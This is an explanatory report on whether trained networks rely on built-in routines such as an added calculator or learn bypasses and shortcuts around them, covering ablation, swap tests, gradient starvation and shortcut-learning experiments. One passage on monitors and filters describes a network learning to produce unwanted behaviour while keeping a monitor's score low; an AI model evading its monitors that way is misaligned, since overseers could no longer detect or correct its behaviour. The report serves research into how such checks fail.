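# Do Neural Networks Use the Correct Routines They Are Given, or Learn Ways Around Them?

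## What it means for a network to use a routine or bypass it

A neural network learns its procedure from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows steps that a programmer wrote. Designers sometimes write part of the network's procedure themselves. They may build exact arithmetic into a model, make it predict named intermediate quantities before its answer, divide it into modules that match the parts of a problem, or attach a detector for forbidden behaviour. The network is then trained with that part in place, and it may or may not end up depending on it.

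*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) adds a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion adjustable numbers. The calculator is a small module inserted after one of the model's earliest layers. It picks two numbers and an operation out of the text, computes the exact result with ordinary arithmetic code, and feeds the digits back into the model. If the prompt is "Calculate 837 + 32" and the model prints 869, the correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the calculator. The calculator computed 869, but Llama's original training probably included many sums, so its later layers may have worked out the answer from the digits in the prompt. To find out, someone has to disable the calculator or make it return a different number, and see what the model prints.

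### Layers, gradients and the residual stream

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), combines it with its stored numbers, called weights, and passes on a new vector. The numbers a network computes for a particular input are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights change only in training. Training measures the network's errors with a single number, the loss, and calculates for each weight how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone increased slightly. Together, these values are called the gradient. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

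The gradient reaches a weight by passing backwards from the loss through every operation in between, but a calculator blocks it. The calculator works on whole digits, so a slight change to its input doesn't change its output, and no useful signal reaches the part of the network that selects the input. Dietz and Klakow therefore trained that part with a second loss, which compares the numbers it selects with the correct ones.

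They also froze Llama's own weights, so training changed only the connections into and out of the calculator. Freezing a component fixes what it computes from a given input, but not what the rest of the network sends it or whether later layers use the result. Learned multipliers, called gates, control how strongly the calculator affects each later token (a word or piece of a word). A gate near zero effectively disconnects the calculator, even though the calculator still works correctly.

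Llama is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, and Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for it. No layer replaces this vector; each layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

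hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + Attnᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + MLPᵢ(h′ᵢ)

Here hᵢ₋₁ is the stream as it enters layer i. Attn, the attention block, brings in information from other tokens. MLP, a small two-layer network, then takes h′ᵢ, the stream with attention's contribution added, and transforms each token's vector separately. At any point, the stream is the original input plus everything the components have added so far.

A signal can therefore always get past any one component. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) worked this out for image networks of the same additive kind in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. If a block computes yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), a signal can go through fᵢ or skip it. Three blocks therefore give 8 routes from input to output, and n blocks give 2ⁿ. Deleting one block leaves half of the routes. An older design without the addition, f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), has only one route,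 so deleting any layer cuts it. When a calculator adds its result to a residual stream, the digits of the question stay in the stream too, so later layers have access to both and information about the question does not have to pass through the calculator.

An open route around the supplied routine makes a bypass possible but doesn't guarantee one. A *bypass* is a learned route that does the routine's job without passing through it. To bypass a calculator, for example, the network needs weights that do the sum, and training has to produce them. A bypass can be correct, as it would be if those weights added correctly on every input. A *shortcut* is a faulty bypass, an easily learned cue or rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change.

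### Four ways to supply a routine

The most direct method is to build the routine in, either as fixed code like the calculator or as weights set by hand. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes how each layer of a hand-built transformer typically adds only to positions in the residual stream vector that still hold zero. Every position therefore receives its value once, and the model resembles a simple program executed line by line. Ordinary training does not impose this rule, and it can also alter the routine itself if the hand-set weights stay trainable.

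Designers can instead supply the correct value of an intermediate step and let training determine how the network computes it. For instance, a bird classifier might be trained on human labels to predict wing colour and beak shape, and then compute the species from those predictions. The layer that holds the predictions is called a concept bottleneck. The labels specify what this layer should contain, but not what else it contains or which of its information the rest of the network uses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) also supervises how the network uses the intermediate step. The designers write a small symbolic model of the task, replace matching intermediate values in the symbolic model and the network, and train the network to match the symbolic model's output.

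A third method provides only a division of labour. The designers split part of the network into blocks with no connections between them, one for each sub-problem, and hope that each block learns its intended function. This gives the network much less than a calculator would, because the designers don't fix what any block computes.

Finally, designers can attach a monitor, which scores a model's activations or outputs for signs of unwanted behaviour, or a filter, which blocks or changes those it classifies as unacceptable. Designers can also add the score to the training loss as a penalty. A monitor does not compute any step of the answer, so the network cannot "use" it as it might use a calculator. Designers want no unwanted behaviour to reach the output undetected, so a bypass is a learned way of producing that behaviour while keeping the score low.

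### Reading a quantity and changing it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity off a network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present at that point, but the network may not use it. Researchers nevertheless often take a probe's success as a sign of use. A probe on the calculator's output, for example, would find the exact sum every time, even with all the gates at zero. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

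Evidence of use has to come from changing the activations. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with something uninformative while the rest of the network runs as normal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the three common versions:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. In a residual stream this amounts to the component adding nothing.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps whatever those inputs have in common and drops what is particular to the present one.
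- Resample ablation inserts the output that the component gave on another input, drawn at random.

The three can give different results for the same component because a replacement value can do damage in two ways. Li and Janson call these deletion, where the network loses information it needed, and spoofing, where the inserted value gives later layers false information. Spoofing can make the input look like a different input or produce a combination of values that never occurred in training. Resampling the calculator's output does both kinds of damage, since the model loses the right sum and receives a wrong one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that zeros can push a model away from the activations it normally produces, so a collapse in performance may reflect how unusual the input is more than how important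 the component is.

The *swap test* uses spoofing deliberately. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, under the hypothesis that one location inside it, L₁, holds the sum of the first two. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations at L₁, which should represent 9. The experimenter then runs it on (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and replaces the activations at L₁ with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network now outputs 9 + 3 = 12. This is the same operation as resample ablation, except that the experimenter chooses the input that supplies the activations and predicts a specific new answer beforehand. Merely damaging the network is unlikely to produce 12, and even less likely to produce the predicted number over many pairs of inputs.

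The same test works for the calculator. We can give the model "Calculate 837 + 32" and replace the calculator's output with its output for 8921 + 45. The model will then print 8966 if it uses the calculator's output and 869 if it gets the sum elsewhere.

### Four outcomes

A network may *depend* on the supplied routine to produce its answers. It may *ignore* the routine, in which case the calculator's output has no effect and the sums are either wrong or computed entirely by a bypass. It may run a *second route in parallel*, with both contributing to the answer. Or it may keep the component but *change its function*. This can happen even to an exact, frozen calculator, since the trainable part that feeds it could send in numbers other than the ones in the question, and later parts could learn to treat the result as a code for something else. The second loss in Dietz and Klakow's design discourages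 this.

| Outcome | Calculator's output removed | 8966 swapped in for 869 |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the calculator | Sums fail | Prints 8966 |
| Ignores it | No change | Prints 869 |
| Second route in parallel | Sums survive in whole or in part | Prints 869, 8966 or a garbled number, depending on the stronger route |
| Changed function | Something fails, possibly not arithmetic | Output changes, but not to 8966 |

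A network can depend on a routine to different degrees, and its dependence can vary from input to input. For example, a model might add small numbers by itself and need the calculator only for long multiplications. Removing a routine also cannot show whether the network ignored it or has another route that fully replaces it, because performance stays the same in both cases. Barez and colleagues distinguish necessity, which is how much performance falls when a component is removed, from sufficiency, which is how much performance survives when everything outside the component is set to reference values. A calculator with a good backup is not necessary, but it and the few parts that connect it to the output might still be enough to produce the answer.

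A bypass is harder to detect when the modules are fixed. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) considers networks in which separate modules are followed by ordinary, fully connected layers. Such a network could in principle do most of its processing in the later layers while the modules pass their inputs along unchanged. Removing a module would then make the network fail, because the later layers would no longer receive its data. Replacing the module's entire output with its output for another input would change the answer as predicted, because the later layers would process that other input instead. Both tests would correctly show that the network depends on the module, but they would wrongly suggest that it uses the intended routine, when the module computes nothing. Only checking what the module's output contains, and whether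 it matches the intended function, would reveal the bypass.

### Two kinds of "routing around"

Researchers describe networks as routing around a component in two situations that have little in common mechanically. In the first, the network learns a bypass during training. The supplied routine is in place, but gradient descent adjusts the weights until some of them do the routine's job by another path. This learned bypass exists before anyone intervenes on the finished network.

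In the other situation, the weights don't change, but ablating a component of a trained model hurts the output less than expected because later components receive different input and so contribute differently. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named this after the monster that grew new heads, but it is more commonly called self-repair. A *backup component* matters little while the main one works, but much more once the main one is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by ablating the main components first, then measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining component has grown. "Repair" may be the wrong word for some of this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts already oppose the main component in the intact model, so removing it only releases that opposition.

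When someone silences a supplied calculator, the network may still produce the answer through a second adding route it learned in training. But compensation after an ablation is poor evidence that a network learned its way around a supplied routine. It also occurs in ordinary language models, where nobody supplied a routine and the main component and its backup both came out of the same training run.

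Studying the learned kind requires intervening during training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, built software that can hold chosen activations at fixed values from the first training step onwards. Removing the calculator from an already trained model tests what that model depends on. If a model trained without the calculator from the start still learns the task, gradient descent can find another route. But whether it would take that route with a working calculator already in place depends on how training divides the work between two routes that both lower the loss.

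## Theory: how gradient descent divides work between two routes

Gradient descent updates the weights attached to a supplied routine in the same way as any other weights. When two routes both give the right answer, the final loss is the same regardless of how much each contributes, so the split depends on the path training took. A model with only two weights is enough to show most of the important behavior. This example was made for this report rather than taken from a published paper, but readers can check each step by hand.

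### A model with two weights

Let the target t be a number that varies between examples, with a mean square of 1. The supplied routine outputs the signal r = t, so it is exactly right. The bypass outputs s = k·t, which carries the same information on a different scale. The network's output is a·r + b·s, and training adjusts the weights a and b, starting from zero. If the loss is half the mean squared error, then substituting for r and s gives

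L = ½(1 − a − kb)²

The bracket is the fraction of the target still missing from the output. Call it e. With very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights at the speeds

da/dτ = e and db/dτ = k·e

where τ is training time (the step size times the number of steps). The bypass weight always grows k times as fast as the routine's weight, so b = ka throughout. Training stops when nothing is missing, at a + kb = 1, which gives a = 1/(1 + k²). The bypass then supplies

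kb = k²/(1 + k²)

of the answer. That is 90% for k = 3 and 10% for k = 1/3. The scale counts twice because a larger signal makes its weight grow faster and also gets more output from each unit of weight. Both networks are perfectly accurate, but a swap test would tell them apart: at k = 3, swapping the routine's output moves the answer only a tenth of the way.

If the routine is already connected when training begins (a = 1, b = 0), the error e is zero, so neither weight gets a gradient, however large k is. If the routine is only half connected (a = 0.5), the two routes divide the remaining half of the target, and at k = 3 the bypass ends up supplying 45% of the full target.

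Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, weakens this protection. A single weight of 1 has a sum of squares of 1, while the pair a = 0.1, b = 0.3 gives the same output with a sum of squares of 0.1. Decay therefore gradually shifts the work to the stronger bypass, even though both routes are correct. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, the shift has a time constant of 100, so the remaining gap shrinks to 37% of its size every 100 units of τ. Freezing a at 1 prevents this shift.

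Finally, make the bypass slightly inaccurate. Let s = 3(t + n), where n is random noise with variance 0.01, so its typical size is a tenth of the target's. Only a = 1, b = 0 now gives zero loss, and the exact routine must win in the end. The weights approach that solution at two speeds, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix of mean products of the two signals:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 3 |
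| s | 3 | 9.09 |

The eigenvalues are about 10.08 and 0.0089, so the time constants, which are their inverses, are about 0.1 and 112. The first fit is roughly 1,100 times faster than the shift to the routine. It removes more than 99% of the loss, and at that point the bypass supplies 89% of the answer. Only the bypass's own noise, which is small, still drives the shift. At τ = 10, a hundred times the first time constant, the bypass still supplies 82%. Cutting the noise variance to a tenth makes the shift take about ten times longer.

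| Setting | Bypass's share after the first fit | Share in the end |
|---|---|---|
| k = 3, both weights start at zero | 90% | 90% |
| k = 1/3, both weights start at zero | 10% | 10% |
| k = 3, routine connected at the start | 0% | 0% |
| k = 3, routine connected, weight decay 0.01 | 0% | 90% |
| k = 3, noisy bypass, both weights start at zero | 89% | 0% |

### What makes a route fast

Routes in real networks pass through several layers, and this depth makes the competition between routes more one-sided. Theorists study this with deep linear networks, which stack layers of weights without the usual nonlinear step between them. These networks can compute only linear functions, but *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that their training is nonlinear, with long plateaus followed by sudden drops in the loss.

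We can see why if we give each route in the two-weight model two weights in a row. The output becomes a₁a₂r + b₁b₂s, and the gradient on a₁ now contains a₂ as a factor, so a route grows faster as its weights get larger. If all four weights start at 0.01 and k = 3, the bypass ends up supplying more than 99.8% of the answer instead of 90%. Theorists call this arrangement a diagonal linear network. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, reports proofs that such networks tend towards sparse solutions, in which a few inputs determine nearly all of the output.

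Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out what makes one pathway learn faster than another in a broader class of models. Their networks consist of linear pathways that gates switch on or off for each example, which lets the network compute nonlinear functions. A pathway learns faster if its input correlates strongly with the correct output, as it does when k is large. It also learns faster if many tasks reuse it, because a weight on many pathways receives gradient from all of them.

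The paper's main example has several kinds of input and several kinds of output, and each pairing is a separate task. A hidden layer that serves every task learns faster than hidden layers dedicated to single tasks, so it comes to dominate the solution. In simulations, this happened reliably once training covered about 40% of the pairings, and the network then also handled pairings left out of training.

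A supplied routine should have an advantage when many tasks need it. A calculator would receive gradient from every kind of sum in the training data, while a bypass that handled only two-digit addition would receive it only from those sums. But Saxe and colleagues specified the gates in advance, and their result depends on small initial weights. A network with large initial weights can fit the data while hardly changing its initial random features. In their experiments, networks learned the training tasks at every initial scale, but only those with small initial weights generalised to new pairings.

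A route can also be fast because the function it computes is simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data perfectly using that feature alone. Their theorem concerns data in which two features each determine the label and all other inputs are noise. The first feature needs only one threshold to separate the classes, while the second needs two because one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides.

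They proved that a network with one hidden layer comes to rely almost entirely on the simple feature within a fixed number of steps, even if the second feature separates the classes by a much wider gap. With d inputs, the network's weights on the simple feature are then roughly √d times as large as its weights on the second, which have barely moved from their random starting values. The proof assumes that only the first layer is trained and that the loss is hinge loss, which is exactly zero for any example the network classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. Such an example produces no gradient for the weights on the second feature, just as the connected routine left the bypass with no gradient.

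Simplicity bias can favour a supplied routine. Addition is a complicated function of the digits in a prompt, but once a calculator has done it, the network only needs to copy the result, so the calculator's output is the simple feature. The bias favours a bypass when the training data contain an even simpler feature that predicts the answer, or when the routine's output is hard for the network to read.

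### How a working route starves the other

Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy loss, under which the error never quite reaches zero. For a choice between two classes, the gradient from each example carries the factor

1/(1 + exp(m))

where m, the margin, is how strongly the network favours the correct class. The factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.0067 at m = 5. A route that gives confident correct answers therefore slows learning in the other route, here about 75-fold, without stopping it completely.

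*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for a case of this, in which features that appear in most examples slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a general definition. Write gᵢ for the strength of feature i in the training data, and zⱼ* for the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

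dzⱼ*/d(gᵢ²) < 0

so that making i stronger leaves the network less responsive to j. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the two overlap slightly across the training examples. The proof assumes two classes, weight decay, and a very wide network whose weights stay so close to their starting values that its output is effectively linear in them.

Their simplest experiment uses two classes of points in a plane. In one version, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that depends on both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap that a straight line can pass through, and the network then relies on the horizontal coordinate and ignores the vertical one. Longer training, ordinary weight decay and a different optimiser do not restore the curved boundary, but penalising the size of the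 network's outputs instead of its weights does. This penalty discourages large margins, so examples that the network can already classify by the horizontal coordinate keep contributing gradient for learning the vertical one.

Those proofs keep the network nearly linear. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) dropped that restriction and trained both layers of a two-layer network. Each input is a list of d values, all 1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule known as XOR, and neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label on all but a fraction λ of the examples.

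The weights for both features grow exponentially at first, but the initial push on the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about √d. Once the shortcut classifies most examples by a large margin, the gradient for XOR shrinks exponentially. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the network trains with the shortcut for as long as it would need to learn XOR without it, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong, as d grows. The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, so it covers only shortcuts that are almost always right.

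Starvation can protect whichever route works first. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) simulated two pathways and temporarily restricted one of them, by analogy with animal experiments in which one eye is kept shut during development. The unrestricted pathway learned all the features. The theory therefore implies that a supplied routine should have a working connection from the first training step. Adding a routine to an already trained model may be too late, because the model may already have a bypass that answers correctly. The routine then receives little gradient, which may have happened to the calculator that Dietz and Klakow added to Llama.

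### Inaccurate bypasses and long training

If the shortcut's error rate λ stays fixed, its mistakes keep supplying gradient to the correct rule. In simulations with 100 inputs and a sufficiently unreliable shortcut, LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the shortcut's weights grow and then shrink, and several neurons picked up XOR at around step 500. They also derived a crossing time for an idealised single neuron, the moment when XOR becomes as strong as the shortcut:

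τ* = log(√γ / w₀) / R, with γ = log((1 − λ)/λ) and R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ

Here w₀ is the initial strength of the XOR feature. With w₀ = 0.01, the crossing time is about 13 for a shortcut that is wrong on 10% of examples, 59 for one wrong on 1%, and 404 for one wrong on 0.1%. As with the noisy bypass in the two-weight model, a nearly perfect shortcut lasts longest because it leaves so little error for the exact route to remove. They describe the fixed-λ results as preliminary, and there is still no proof for the full network. In their simulations, the shortcut also persisted in separate neurons after the XOR feature became dominant.

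*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) makes a related prediction without following the gradient. It treats learning as compression, which minimizes the combined length of a rule and the corrections it needs. For instance, correcting a shortcut that is wrong on 1% of examples takes about 0.08 bits per example, so a correct rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total after about 12,000 examples. If the shortcut makes no mistakes, the longer rule never gives a shorter total, however much data there is. A supplied routine changes this calculation because the designers have already written the long part, and the network presumably needs to encode only the connection to it.

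*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how one strategy replaced another in a small transformer. Each training example showed two labelled images and a third to label. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and every class kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the matching image's label or store each class's label in its weights. It first learned to copy, then switched to a mixed strategy that recalled the label from its weights, but only when that label appeared in the example.

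They reproduced this with a simple loss that multiplies the errors of the two strategies, so getting either one right is nearly enough to make the loss small. A small constant, μ, added to the copying error makes copying slightly worse in the long run, and another term discourages the network from keeping both strategies. Copying appears quickly and then fades when μ is above zero, but it persists when μ is zero. To test this in the transformer, they made the matching image identical to the one the network had to label, which should make copying as accurate as recall, and copying persisted. In a separate experiment, they trained a network until the recall strategy was complete before giving it data that allowed both, and copying never emerged. Both results agree with the two-weight model, in which a fast route persists if it is as accurate as the alternative, and a route that is already complete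 can prevent another from forming.

How much a network relies on a routine can thus depend on when someone measures it. After a short run with a slightly inaccurate bypass, the network may seem unable to learn to use the routine when it only needs more training. Longer training helps only if the bypass makes errors on the training data. If a shortcut is correct on every training example, the network can keep using it indefinitely. Shah and colleagues also trained networks on data in which the simple feature was only 95% predictive and every complex one was perfectly predictive, and the networks still used only the simple one. The shift that theory predicts may therefore come too late for an ordinary training run.

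### Where linear models stop being a guide

The linear results mostly describe gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, found that large steps can reverse the outcome. This happens because gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a solution whose sharpness (how steeply the loss curves around it) exceeds 2/η. Among the solutions the paper analyses, those that put everything on one pathway are sharper than those that share the work. For two pathways of 20 layers each and a target of strength 1, the single-path solution has sharpness 20 and the evenly shared one about 10.7, so any step size above 0.1 makes the single-path solution unstable.

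In this setting, one pathway still takes over at first. The output then starts to oscillate around the target, which shifts work to the other pathway until the network reaches a flatter solution. Small steps favour the shallower of two pathways, while large steps shift some of its work to the deeper one. Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a small nonlinear network. The two-weight model cannot show it because its loss has the same curvature everywhere. With large steps, a network given a routine is more likely to use it in parallel with a second route than to rely entirely on either one.

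Random variation between batches of examples may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models features as competing strategies and concludes that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while small random batches favour the correct features. LaBonte and Muthukumar also train on random batches, but their seemingly contradictory result applies under different conditions. Their proof requires very large batches, which average out most of the noise, and covers a limited training period, whereas the game-theoretic result concerns the long run. Neither result settles what happens at the batch sizes and training lengths that practitioners use.

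Real routes also share parts, while r and s in the two-weight model are separate. In the transformer that Singh and colleagues studied, copying and recall used the same second layer and competed only over the first. When the training data allowed only copying, the network stopped improving for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it a second layer from a network that had learned recall. A supplied routine could similarly help a network learn a way around it. For example, a network that learns to find the two numbers in a prompt and send them to a calculator could also use those numbers in an adding circuit of its own.

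When a network could form any of several circuits, it is hard to predict which one it will learn. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies a three-layer transformer that can build the same copying mechanism, called an induction head, in three different ways. Two of the circuits share a component and help each other, while the third competes with both. Which one forms depends on the initial weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a network's prediction as a weighted mixture of two subcircuits, much like a·r + b·s. But one of those subcircuits forms abruptly, so near the tipping point almost every network either develops it or memorises instead. A smooth formula such as k²/(1 + k²) would not capture this abrupt change.

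The effect of weight decay can depend on timing too. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that can either store the answer to each combination of inputs or learn shared weights that compute it. The two solutions develop at different speeds, and weight decay favours the shared computation if it acts between their characteristic times. In the two-weight model, by contrast, decay favours whichever combination of weights is smallest, regardless of when it acts.

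The linear model's largest simplification is that it assumes the bypass signal s already exists. A real network may have to learn the adding circuit that produces s, and it gets little gradient for doing so while a connected calculator already gives the right answers. The two-weight model is therefore most realistic when the bypass already exists, either as an easy cue in the data or as a skill from earlier training. When the network would have to learn a difficult computation from scratch, the model probably overstates the bypass's share of the work.

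## Shortcut experiments: the correct feature is available and an easier one is used

The proofs above concern simplified networks. To test ordinary networks, experimenters build datasets in which two features predict the answer, one correct and one merely easy, and check which one the trained network relies on. The network has to learn to extract the correct feature from the input, because none of these experiments supplies a working routine. This puts the correct feature at a disadvantage that a calculator would not have. The experiments are therefore direct evidence about competition between two learned routes, but only indirect evidence about a component that works from the first step.

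*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training examples and on new examples from the same source, but fails when examples differ systematically from the training data. A network that uses a shortcut can therefore score well on standard benchmarks. The paper distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting, where a rule works only on the training examples, and from the intended rule, which works in all these cases.

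Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and its accuracy on similar images would not have revealed which. When stars and moons appeared in other places, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned location. Which feature is easy depends on the network as well as the data. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

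### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that each had one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two standard image networks on sets where two of these features always went together, so that either one gave the label. Then they froze the networks and trained linear probes to read each feature from the upper layers. One feature was always much easier to read than the other. From easiest to hardest, the order was colour, shape and texture, the same order as in untrained networks. In some layers, the harder feature became even harder to read than before training, although it predicted every label.

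Their second experiment directly measured which feature the network used. Each input was a list of 32 binary digits. The first 16 held an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the rest held a hard one that requires an XOR computation. The hard feature matched the label on 90% of examples, while the experimenters varied the easy one between 50% and 100%. To measure reliance on one feature, they tested the network on data where the other was uninformative. The network used the hard feature when the easy one was weak, but once the easy feature matched the label on 80% of examples, the network relied on it more than on the hard one, which was still more reliable. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, so in this case the network was not representing the correct feature and ignoring it.

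"Easy" can mean several things, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated them. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label. Its *availability* is how readily a network can extract it from the input. They built inputs as

x = αₛwₛzₛ + α_c w_c z_c

where zₛ is the shortcut, z_c is the correct feature, and each w is a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. The multipliers α control availability in the same way that k scaled the bypass in the two-weight model. Since the two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtracted the ideal classifier's reliance from the network's and called the difference shortcut bias.

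When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the stronger one. With a large enough difference in strength, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. A shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong produced a clear bias, which grew as the experimenters added layers. For a very wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer, their theory predicts a bias towards the stronger feature whenever it has the larger product αμ, where α is the feature's strength and μ is the distance of each class's average from the decision boundary, in standard deviations. Since μ is about 1.28 for a 90% predictive feature and 1.04 for an 85% predictive one, the less predictive feature would need to be only about 1.24 times as strong. This threshold is only a rough guide because the derivation assumes very little noise.

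They also proved that linear networks have no availability bias, but in a narrow sense. The proof considers only whether rescaling a feature changes the form of the learned function, and in their linear case only one form is possible. That function still weights each feature by the square of its strength, so the proof is consistent with the two-weight model, where a signal three times as strong supplied 90% of the answer. The linear networks in their experiments nevertheless came fairly close to the ideal classifier, probably because neither feature was perfect and the remaining errors kept correcting the weights, as they did with the noisy bypass.

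The same bias appeared in images. A network that classified pictures containing a coloured circle and a coloured square relied on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues then used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. Covering parts of the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on those birds.

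*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rose with the correlation between the shortcut and the true label, so availability is not always independent of predictivity. Still, these experiments suggest that designers of a supplied routine should consider how its output enters the network. If a calculator adds its digits only weakly to the residual stream, the network may make little use of them, even if they are exact.

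### Last-layer retraining

A network can also compute the correct feature and then give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested for this by replacing only the last layer, which turns the network's final features into a score for each class:

1. Train the whole network as usual on data in which a misleading cue usually matches the label.
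2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Assemble a small dataset in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. For Waterbirds, this means as many waterbirds on land as on water, and the same for landbirds.
4. Train a new last layer on this dataset, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. Repeat this with ten different balanced samples and average the resulting weights.

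They judged the result by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the network handles worst.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
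| CivilComments | Toxic or neutral comment | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The new layer's only input was the output of the frozen layers, so that output must already have contained the information it needed. Average accuracy fell because the cue does help on the common combinations. A further test used a network trained on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. The network classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly, but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background.

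The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and may have learned about birds there. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck. The vehicle always matched the label. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, a new linear layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When the digit always matched, the original network got 0% of the worst group right, and the vehicle was much harder to recover. Even then, a new layer could recover the correct feature when the vehicles were replaced with easier pictures, such as other digits. Hermann and Lampinen's hard feature may have disappeared because XOR is difficult to learn from the 256 examples they used.

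Later work clarified why the method helps. Other researchers had found that retraining the last layer on held-out data improved accuracy on the worst group even without deliberate balancing of the groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) traced the gains mainly to held-out data that happened to be better balanced than the training data. Its experiments did not support the initial hypothesis that training dynamics were responsible. When the balance was the same, retraining did not help, so a new last layer will rely on the shortcut again if the shortcut predicts the labels in its training data as well as before.

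The fault can extend beyond the last layer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical images and found that it could help the worst group but left the networks susceptible to misleading cues. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) retrained networks block by block and found that the earlier blocks mostly encoded the shortcut, while the later ones mostly lost the correct feature. If a network ignores a supplied calculator, it might be enough to retrain only the layers that take the calculator's output as input, using sums that the bypass gets wrong, but the medical results suggest that this would not always work.

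### Grokking: from memorising to computing

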